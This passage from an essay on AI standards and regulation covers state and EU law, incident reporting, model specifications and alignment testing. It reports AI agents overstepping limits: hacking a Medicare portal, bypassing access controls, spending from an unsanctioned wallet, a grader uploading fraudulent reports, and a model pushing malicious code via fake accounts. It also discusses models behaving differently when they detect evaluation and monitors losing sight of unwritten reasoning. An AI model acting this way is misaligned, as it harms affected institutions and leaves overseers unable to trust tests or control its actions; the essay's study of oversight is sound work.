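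State laws go further for the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which gives even voluntary standards some indirect legal weight. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

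These laws address one weakness of the voluntary commitments, because a company that breaks its own published framework now risks a penalty. They do less about weak promises, since the company still writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes the new version with a justification. The penalty is also small. California's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. By comparison, the Commission can fine a company that breaches the EU's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

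### Federal licensing without a published standard

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

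That description seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models for nearly three weeks will not treat the next request as optional. The government acted much faster than European law could have, which would be an advantage if a model were dangerous. However, The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, developers can't know in advance what will pass, and the public can't tell whether the government held back a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. The EU, by contrast, has published its rules but keeps postponing them.

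### The dispute over regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more formal system, with legislation that would make leading AI companies assess their risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

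Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. There are reasons to suspect this here. Anthropic already publishes risk assessments and hosts evaluators from METR, so a law requiring both would change little for it, while a newcomer would have to build the same arrangements from nothing. A compulsory wait also hurts the leading companies less if their closest rivals have to wait too. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and agreement among the largest companies in a market usually deserves suspicion.

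On the other hand, the plan is aimed at the companies making the most advanced models, so it would hardly affect a start-up selling hiring software. The power to block training would affect these companies first, including Anthropic. A company that only wanted protection from small rivals would more likely ask for a rule that requires expensive paperwork from everyone.

The charge also concerns the motives of whoever proposes the rules, and a rule can be good for the public even if it suits its author. The useful lesson from Sacks is that AI companies shouldn't write the thresholds and tests. This lesson applies at least as strongly to the current federal arrangement, because a firm with friends in government can benefit more easily from unpublished criteria than from a statute its rivals can read.

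### Compliance costs and large firms

Binding standards could favour large firms because many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. Verification might add €3,000 to €7,500. In a supporting study, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system would pay much less.

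A cost of €71,400 is about 3.6% of annual turnover for a firm that turns over €2 million, and less than 0.01% for one that turns over €2 billion. These estimates are older than the standards, so the real costs could be quite different, but the gap between small and large firms would probably remain.

The fines give small firms a weak incentive to comply. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company faces up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a small one faces whichever is lower. The firm with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000, less than the estimated cost of maintaining its quality management system for a year. Authorities can also order it to withdraw its software, a threat that probably matters more to it than the fine.

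Evidence from data protection law suggests that the worry about competition is reasonable. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. This was the effect of a whole law, so it doesn't show what a technical standard would do by itself.

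The 2026 regulation lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, submit simplified technical documents on an official form, which outside assessors must accept. Many small companies can also simplify parts of their quality management. The regulation states that this must not reduce the protection people get. That will be difficult to guarantee, because a biased hiring system does the same harm to an applicant regardless of the size of the company that made it.

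*Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) examines the challenges the Act's standards pose for AI providers and recommends changes. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would have to comply, and also runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has an interest on both sides.

The best reply to the competition objection is that a small firm is usually worse off with a law and no standard. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards, every provider has to work out its own way to prove compliance. A large company can pay lawyers and statisticians to defend its method, while a start-up would much rather follow an agreed method and get the presumption of conformity. Late standards therefore hurt small firms more, although the postponement gives them more time to wait for the missing standards.

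## Monitoring systems in use and revising the standard

If an invoice agent passes an audit in March, the auditors' evidence may be out of date by June. The supplier of the underlying model may have updated it, or the invoice company may have started selling the agent to hospitals, whose debtors are often ill and were not covered by the audit.

Rare failures can escape an audit even if nothing changes. Suppose the agent threatens to contact a debtor's employer once in every 100,000 messages. An auditor who reads 1,000 messages has about a 1% chance of seeing such a threat. But if 50 firms each send 100,000 messages a month, about 50 debtors a month will receive one. Each debtor sees only one threat, so somebody has to collect the complaints to discover that they share a cause.

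### What developers must report

Under the UN driving regulations, manufacturers must monitor their cars after sale and report "critical and significant occurrences". Connected Automated Driving reports that each car must also record safety-relevant data about its automated driving. The drafters have been writing guidance to define the thresholds for a critical occurrence. In a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE suggested that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify that. This is sensible for a car that once brakes slightly late, but the manufacturer's employees will usually be the first to judge frequency and severity.

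Neither UN regulation applied to American robotaxis in November 2026. Countries still have to write the global technical regulation into their own law. The other, Regulation No. 185, isn't yet in force anywhere because governments have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). It fails if more than a fifth of them object. The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, which specify what data manufacturers must report to approval authorities about vehicles in use. In the United States, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes.

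The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act tells them to do so "without undue delay", and the code of practice turns this into days:

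| Incident | High-risk systems, under the Act | General-purpose models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods, and they start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't look for incidents therefore has longer to report them. The duty for high-risk systems will also have little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

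### Waymo on California's freeways

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides and issued a recall because its cars had trouble detecting construction zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company resumed freeway service later in the year.

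On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways under both its commercial service and driverless testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which had continued despite corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo withdrew from freeways in all five areas where it had been using them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto,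 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The state permit was the decisive part of the monitoring system. The federal recall process had recorded the fault in June, but whatever Waymo changed afterwards evidently didn't fix it. An order to report crashes was little help, since Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions. Waymo's excellent injury record couldn't have revealed the problem either, since it comes mostly from city streets.

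The DMV took six days because it could act on a hazard without waiting for an injury. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no timetable. The ban sends passengers back to human drivers, but Waymo has driven too little on freeways for anyone to know whether its cars are safer there. The possible danger of that switch would be a strong objection to a ban on city streets, which this one doesn't cover.

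The DMV's authority also ends at the state line, so road workers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin got the same protection only because Waymo chose to provide it.

### The Medicare breach

Some failures of autonomous systems are harder to notice than a car on the wrong side of a row of cones. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server, and OpenAI took nearly two months to notice.

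Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents a minister tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had been given the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

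| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Monitoring agents as they run |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A reporting deadline |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A designated recipient with a duty to pass it on |

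The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

A five-day deadline like the one in the European code would have moved OpenAI's notice from 10 September to 17 August at the latest. A good notification law would also have given the company a suitable place to send it. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. But 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and a duty to report what a company knows can't shorten that stage. The evidence had been in OpenAI's own records all along, and the company found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions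 of agent evaluation and training runs".

The European deadline may also not have covered such a breach. The agent read program files and left a small test file on the server, but it apparently took no patient data, so a company could argue that the breach wasn't "serious". Services Australia still needed to know, because other people could have used the same security hole. A law could therefore set a lower threshold for warning a system's owner than for reporting to a regulator. Australia could include such a rule in the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

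### OpenAI's 19 published cases

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and the company published six reports. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), it also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases.

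Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest reports all describe incidents in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model grading the agent's work didn't consistently treat this as a problem. In another case, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

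The figure of 19 covers only what OpenAI found and decided to publish, so it does not measure how often the company's agents misbehave. A competitor that looked less hard or kept quiet would appear safer. Requiring every developer to report incidents, using a common definition, would remove that incentive to stay quiet.

The voluntary scheme still has some value. OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of that activity for misalignment. The most recent of the 19 cases, in which an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, happened on 6 October and became public within ten days. Better monitoring should lead to quick reports like this, though one case doesn't prove that the monitoring works.

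European regulators are still trying to establish basic facts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The first two questions suggest that it probably didn't have complete reports. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' declarations about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

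### Whether standards are too slow

Incident reports can improve a standard only if someone revises it in time. Critics argue that standards bodies are hopelessly slow for this technology, and the dates strongly support them.

IEEE 7000 took five years to develop. How long the UN driving rules took depends on the starting point. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Canada's representative traces the work back a decade, to early groups on automated driving and steering. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) reports five years of work on the drafts themselves. The last two years alone involved 35 meetings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

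OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra by mid-October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the company released a new flagship every two or three months, it would release 20 to 30 in the time it took to write IEEE 7000.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new model doesn't make every requirement obsolete. A ban on messaging debtors after 8 p.m. works equally well for any model. Tests go out of date faster than prohibitions. A test of whether a chatbot writes rude messages is of little use for an agent that can break into a server. The technology can also arrive later than expected. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving, which failed to come true. But Waymo was carrying passengers long before those rules existed.

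### Four ways to keep up

Some defenders of standards reply that process standards age slowly. IEEE 7000 came out before ChatGPT, yet researchers could still use its terms to describe the failings of a careers chatbot. It has lasted partly because it lets each design team set its own pass marks, which also makes it less precise. Processes can become outdated too. Putting all the checks just before release makes sense only if a system can't do much harm until then, but the agent that breached Medicare was an internal one.

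Codes of practice are quicker to write than standards. The EU's code for general-purpose models took less than ten months, from the opening meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, but independent chairs wrote the text and didn't need everyone's agreement. The code therefore has less consensus behind it than a standard, and companies can refuse to sign it. A company can change its own framework even faster, but it can also use that freedom to weaken its commitments, as Zhu found.

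Standards bodies can also speed up their drafting. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip some formal votes and asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed AI standards before the working groups reviewed them. A year later, only the quality management standard was finished. The measures save time but give up some consensus, because fewer people write the drafts and some objections must wait for the next edition.

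The Commission's October 2026 proposal would make broader changes. EUbusiness reports that the Commission expects its own proposal to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Even in four years, OpenAI would release 16 to 24 flagship models at its recent pace. The more useful change may be to let companies use interim documents to support a claim of conformity before the full standard is finished. Companies would have guidance sooner, but they could build a product around a clause that the committee later drops.

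The proposal would also allow more use of specifications written outside the European system, under certain safeguards. These may already exist when legislators need them, though European consumers and trade unions may have had no part in writing them. The Commission also wants stronger duties to include civil society, academics and public authorities. This would probably make standards fairer but some of them slower to write, since there would be more people to persuade. The Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to any of these changes.

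The remaining reply is that incidents can trigger revisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls operational experience the true test of these systems and says the rules should change as evidence accumulates. The UN has some ways to do this. It has extended the drafting group's mandate by three years, and the group has already listed in-service monitoring among the provisions to improve. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on applying the regulations first met on 15 October 2026 and can propose amendments.

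The Waymo case suggests a division of labour between regulators and standards committees. A regulator with power over a permit could stop the dangerous driving within six days, which is too little time for any committee to amend a standard. The committee can then study the incidents more slowly and decide, for example, whether every manufacturer should have to test its cars on unannounced lane closures.

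Revising a standard in response to incidents still has drawbacks. After an alarming failure, politicians will want a new clause quickly, which leaves less time to reach consensus or word it precisely. Committees will also learn most about the failures that people notice and report. Debtors who are too ashamed to complain about an invoice agent won't appear in the incident data, so the standard for that agent would also need someone to read a sample of its ordinary messages every year.

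## What standards need from alignment research, and what they add to it

Suppose the person who reads a yearly sample of the invoice agent's messages finds that it has begun to threaten debtors who mention an illness. A standard can forbid such threats, set the size of the next sample and require the company to correct the fault. But the company's engineers also need to know how to change the agent so that it stops making threats, and how to check whether it has stopped. Answering those questions takes technical alignment research, because a committee can't settle them by consensus.

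Roughly, a standard sets a requirement and defines what counts as proof of meeting it, while alignment research supplies ways to make systems meet the requirement and to measure whether they do. A committee can easily write "the agent shall not deceive debtors", but researchers still lack a reliable way to make an agent comply or to tell whether it has.

Researchers also need standards writers to provide, first, clear definitions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers, most of them from computer science, and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Two teams that both report progress on alignment may therefore be measuring different things. The paper defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. If this is right, no certificate could permanently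 establish that a system is aligned.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the objective a designer gives an AI system with a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, writing more clauses costs money, and some of what they care about, such as whether a worker was considerate, is hard to prove in court.

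Designers have the same difficulties. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, knowing that the employer would be angry and that a court would expect reasonable care. Law and custom supply the terms missing from the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers study how to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions by drawing on these outside institutions, as people do.

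Better rules are therefore not enough to align a system. A longer rulebook still has gaps, if fewer of them, and a capable agent will meet situations that the rule writers never considered. The invoice agent's rules may set limits on messaging debtors but not mention their neighbours. A human debt collector would understand that writing to the neighbours is not allowed either, and the agent needs some way to reach the same conclusion.

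Economists have also studied jobs that an employer can measure only in part. If a school pays teachers by test results, teachers have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out, and a larger bonus makes this worse. Sometimes the school does better with a weak incentive or none. Similarly, the more strongly a developer rewards the invoice agent for money recovered, the more the agent may sacrifice courtesy, which is harder to score. So adding a precise requirement to a standard can weaken the protection of an unmeasured value, even if nobody games the measure as Goodhart's law describes.

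### Specifications that enter training

A model specification is the closest thing AI companies have to a standard for conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's version a "formal framework for model behavior". Developers use a model specification to train the model itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 isn't built into the invoice agent.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and now organises it around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", which is the same problem that incomplete contracts pose. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance. It uses the preamble to interpret ambiguous passages, much as a judge might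 use a contract's stated purpose.

Standards distinguish "shall" from "should", and OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks rules by who can override them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that only the Spec itself can contain root-level rules. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and even an implied wish is enough to override a guideline. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

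For the invoice agent, that chain runs from OpenAI to the invoice company to the creditor, and doesn't include the debtor. The value of care covers the circumstances of the people a model affects, but those people can't give the model instructions. The October revision also moved the duty to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports a view that it changes little in practice. The change could matter here, because the creditor may be able to waive a duty that mostly benefits the debtor.

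Anthropic and Microsoft have also published comparable documents. Anthropic calls the specification for its Claude models a constitution. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, described in THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
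| General approach | Values and rules, ranked by who can override them | Character and judgement, with a few absolute limits | Human control ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing the task |
| Human oversight | Models should support oversight, correction and shutdown | Models should not undermine legitimate oversight | Models must accept shutdown, and fail a task rather than work around the rules |
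| Role in training | Used, but current models don't fully reflect the October version | Used | Not yet used; a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027 |

Microsoft's rule about failing a task is the easiest of these to test, because an assessor can set a task that nobody can finish without breaking a rule. But it helps least when the rules don't cover the case. Anthropic's emphasis on character helps more there, since an agent with good judgement might leave the neighbours alone even if no rule mentions them. It is harder to test, though, because two assessors could disagree about whether the agent's judgement was good.

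Each company wrote its own document without going through anything like a standards committee, so the earlier objections about fair procedure apply more strongly to these documents.

### How training uses the text

Developers have to train a model to follow a specification, because they can't write it in directly like a rule in ordinary software. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model first answers a large number of prompts, many of which invite bad behaviour. The developers then show it a principle from the constitution and have it criticise and rewrite its own answer. For example, a draft message that threatens to tell a debtor's employer about the debt might become one that explains how to dispute the bill. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.

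In the next stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use thousands of these choices to train a scoring system. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. The developers give a model the relevant rules and collect examples in which it reasons about them before answering. A second model, which also has the rules, discards the poor examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. Afterwards they use reinforcement learning, again with an AI judge that can read the rules.

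Both methods change what a model tends to do, but neither guarantees its behavior. A model can fail to learn a principle because the examples were unrepresentative or the judge misread it. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI said that current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

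The developer therefore has to test whether the text has had its intended effect. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes collecting difficult prompts for each principle, some written by models and reviewed by experts. This is close to a conformity test, except that the same company writes the requirement, trains the model on it, and designs and grades the test.

### Testing a specification with conflicting values

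A specification can also be at fault even when a model has learned it well. Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They paired values that can conflict and used AI to generate more than 300,000 queries that each made it hard to satisfy both values in a pair. For example, a query might ask an invoice agent for a message that gets a sick customer to pay today, which sets effectiveness against compassion.

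They put the queries to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 queries. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five broke it on the same query 5 to 13 times as often where the models disagreed strongly. In such cases, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other and principles that reasonable readers could interpret differently. The AI judges that assessed compliance agreed with one another only moderately.

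The method resembles what standards bodies do when they send identical samples to several laboratories. If competent laboratories get different results, the written procedure is probably too loose. A committee could use disagreement between models to find, with little effort, which clauses of a draft need rewriting before any product exists.

The figure of 70,000 doesn't measure how often models face such conflicts in ordinary use, because the researchers built the queries to be difficult. Models from different companies may also disagree because their makers chose different priorities. The comparison among OpenAI's models is better evidence about the text, though OpenAI has since revised that text.

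Rewriting can remove a contradiction that came from careless drafting, but the conflict between getting the money and being kind to the customer would remain. The authors have to choose between the two, or leave the choice to the model and accept that assessors will sometimes disagree with its decision.

### Tests that a model recognises

All the tests described so far rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in deployment. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made cars behave differently during emissions tests. A language model may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it, because it can often infer from the details of a task that it is probably being evaluated. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

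The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published findings on 2 December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving any differently. A careful employee may likewise wonder whether a strange phone call is a security exercise and still handle it as usual. The 96% figure also comes from a single test, and the report gives no matching figure for real work. A model that has the same suspicion in most of its real tasks may behave the same way in them as it does in the test.

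cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, presses this distinction. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read some of Mythos 5.2's internal states and found that awareness of a test was connected with a concrete choice in 43% of its behavioural audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. That is more worrying than mere suspicion. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

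The value of a certificate depends on the size of the effect. In a hypothetical case, an agent misbehaves in 5% of its real tasks. It recognises 96% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of them, but in the rest it behaves as it does in real tasks. An assessor who runs 1,000 tests sees about two failures instead of 50, because the agent recognises 960 of the tests and misbehaves in only 5% of the remaining 40.

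More generally, if p is the real failure rate, r is the share of tests the agent recognises, and s is the share of its usual failures that recognition prevents, then:

> failure rate in tests = p × (1 − r × s)

With p at 5% and r at 96%, everything depends on s:

| Share of failures that recognition prevents (s) | Expected failures in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Half | 26 |
| All | 2 |

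The 96% figure is something like r, but only for one test. It gives no information about s, so nobody can use it to calculate how much AISI's or anyone else's results understate a model's failures.

Running more tests doesn't help in the hypothetical case. With 100,000 tests, the assessor would see about 200 failures and become very confident in a rate of 0.2%, which is 25 times too low. There is also a 13% chance that the first 1,000 tests would show no failures, in which case the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at 0.3%. Looking only at the 40 unrecognised tests gives a fairer estimate, but two failures in 40 are compatible with a real rate from about 0.6% to 17%.

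A person who read 1,000 of the agent's real messages would find about 50 bad ones. That is a good reason to keep sampling after release when the failures are rude messages. But an assessor can't wait for real cases when an agent could break into a hospital's network, so alignment researchers have to find out how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its situation. One approach is to dampen the model's internal signals associated with suspecting a test and see what changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

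A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows how hard test results are to interpret. In an AISI hacking exercise that deliberately gave models internet access, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. A certifier with only the test scores could not tell which explanation was right, though better training would mean a safer product and awareness of the evaluation might not.

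A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. For example, it may attack a network because it believes the network is imaginary. Anthropic's constitution calls for consistent behaviour whether or not a model thinks it is being observed, and OpenAI's revised Spec has a root-level rule that models should treat side effects as real even in an apparent simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. These requirements are sensible, but a developer can't verify that a model meets them just by running more tests that the model recognises as tests.

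### Oversight as a research problem

Many standards also rely on monitoring systems in use. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which draws on 25 expert interviews, identifies three abilities on which AI safety increasingly depends: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Certification, in-service monitoring and incident reporting each require one of these abilities.

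AISI's December paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are declining, some faster than expected. One such property is models' reliance on written reasoning. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. When models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads their written reasoning can detect less.

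Monitoring remains useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. But a clause that requires a company to "monitor the agent's reasoning" could provide less protection over time, even if its wording stays the same. Standards writers would do better to require evidence of what share of planted failures the monitor catches, with new evidence for each new model.

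### Measurable targets and conditions for release

Standards also give researchers goals to work toward. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

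This was possible because someone had already defined the failures and built tests for them. An agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. If a standard defined "humiliating a debtor" well enough to test, human or AI researchers could presumably work on reducing it in the same way. The work on definitions in earlier steps may therefore be more valuable now than when improving a score took a team of specialists several months.

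The results come from small models and may not carry over to the largest ones. Heavy optimisation against the ten scores is also likely to make them less reliable measures (Goodhart's law), so an assessor would want to hold some tests back. The ten scores also cover only failures that someone has already characterised.

A standard can also make the score a condition for release. OpenAI applied such a condition to itself in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks.

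This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially valuable product. Researchers had measured something, OpenAI had set a threshold, and the company acted on the result. But OpenAI could have changed the threshold, and outsiders can't tell how far below it the model fell or whether a rival would have released the same model.

Anthropic made a different decision that month and released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Both decisions may have been right, but without a common scale, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted the risk that Anthropic rated "low".

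The argument behind Anthropic's rating at least rests on several kinds of evidence rather than a single examination. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which resembles a safety case, Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the alignment assessment, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

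### Whether standards are premature

One objection is that standards should wait until researchers have solved alignment. Nobody can yet certify that a model has the goals its makers intended, and a committee that tries may write today's crude tests into law. AISI states the premise in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026): "Alignment is not solved".

AISI instead concludes that oversight is all the more important. Engineers have often written useful standards before they fully understood the danger. American mechanical engineers adopted their first boiler code in 1914, after decades of explosions. They didn't need A. A. Griffith's theory of how cracks spread, published in 1920, to require thicker plates and regular inspection.

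The comparison with boilers is limited because a model, unlike a boiler, may behave better when it is being inspected. The comparison still supports requirements that work even if a model is misaligned, such as restricting which files the invoice agent can open, keeping logs and reporting incidents. It doesn't support certifying that an agent is honest. The objection seems correct on that point for now, and a standard that claimed to define a passing score for honesty would probably have to be withdrawn.

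If standards bodies wait for more research, companies will keep selling agents in the meantime, and customers will rely on whatever tests the sellers chose to run.

### False assurance

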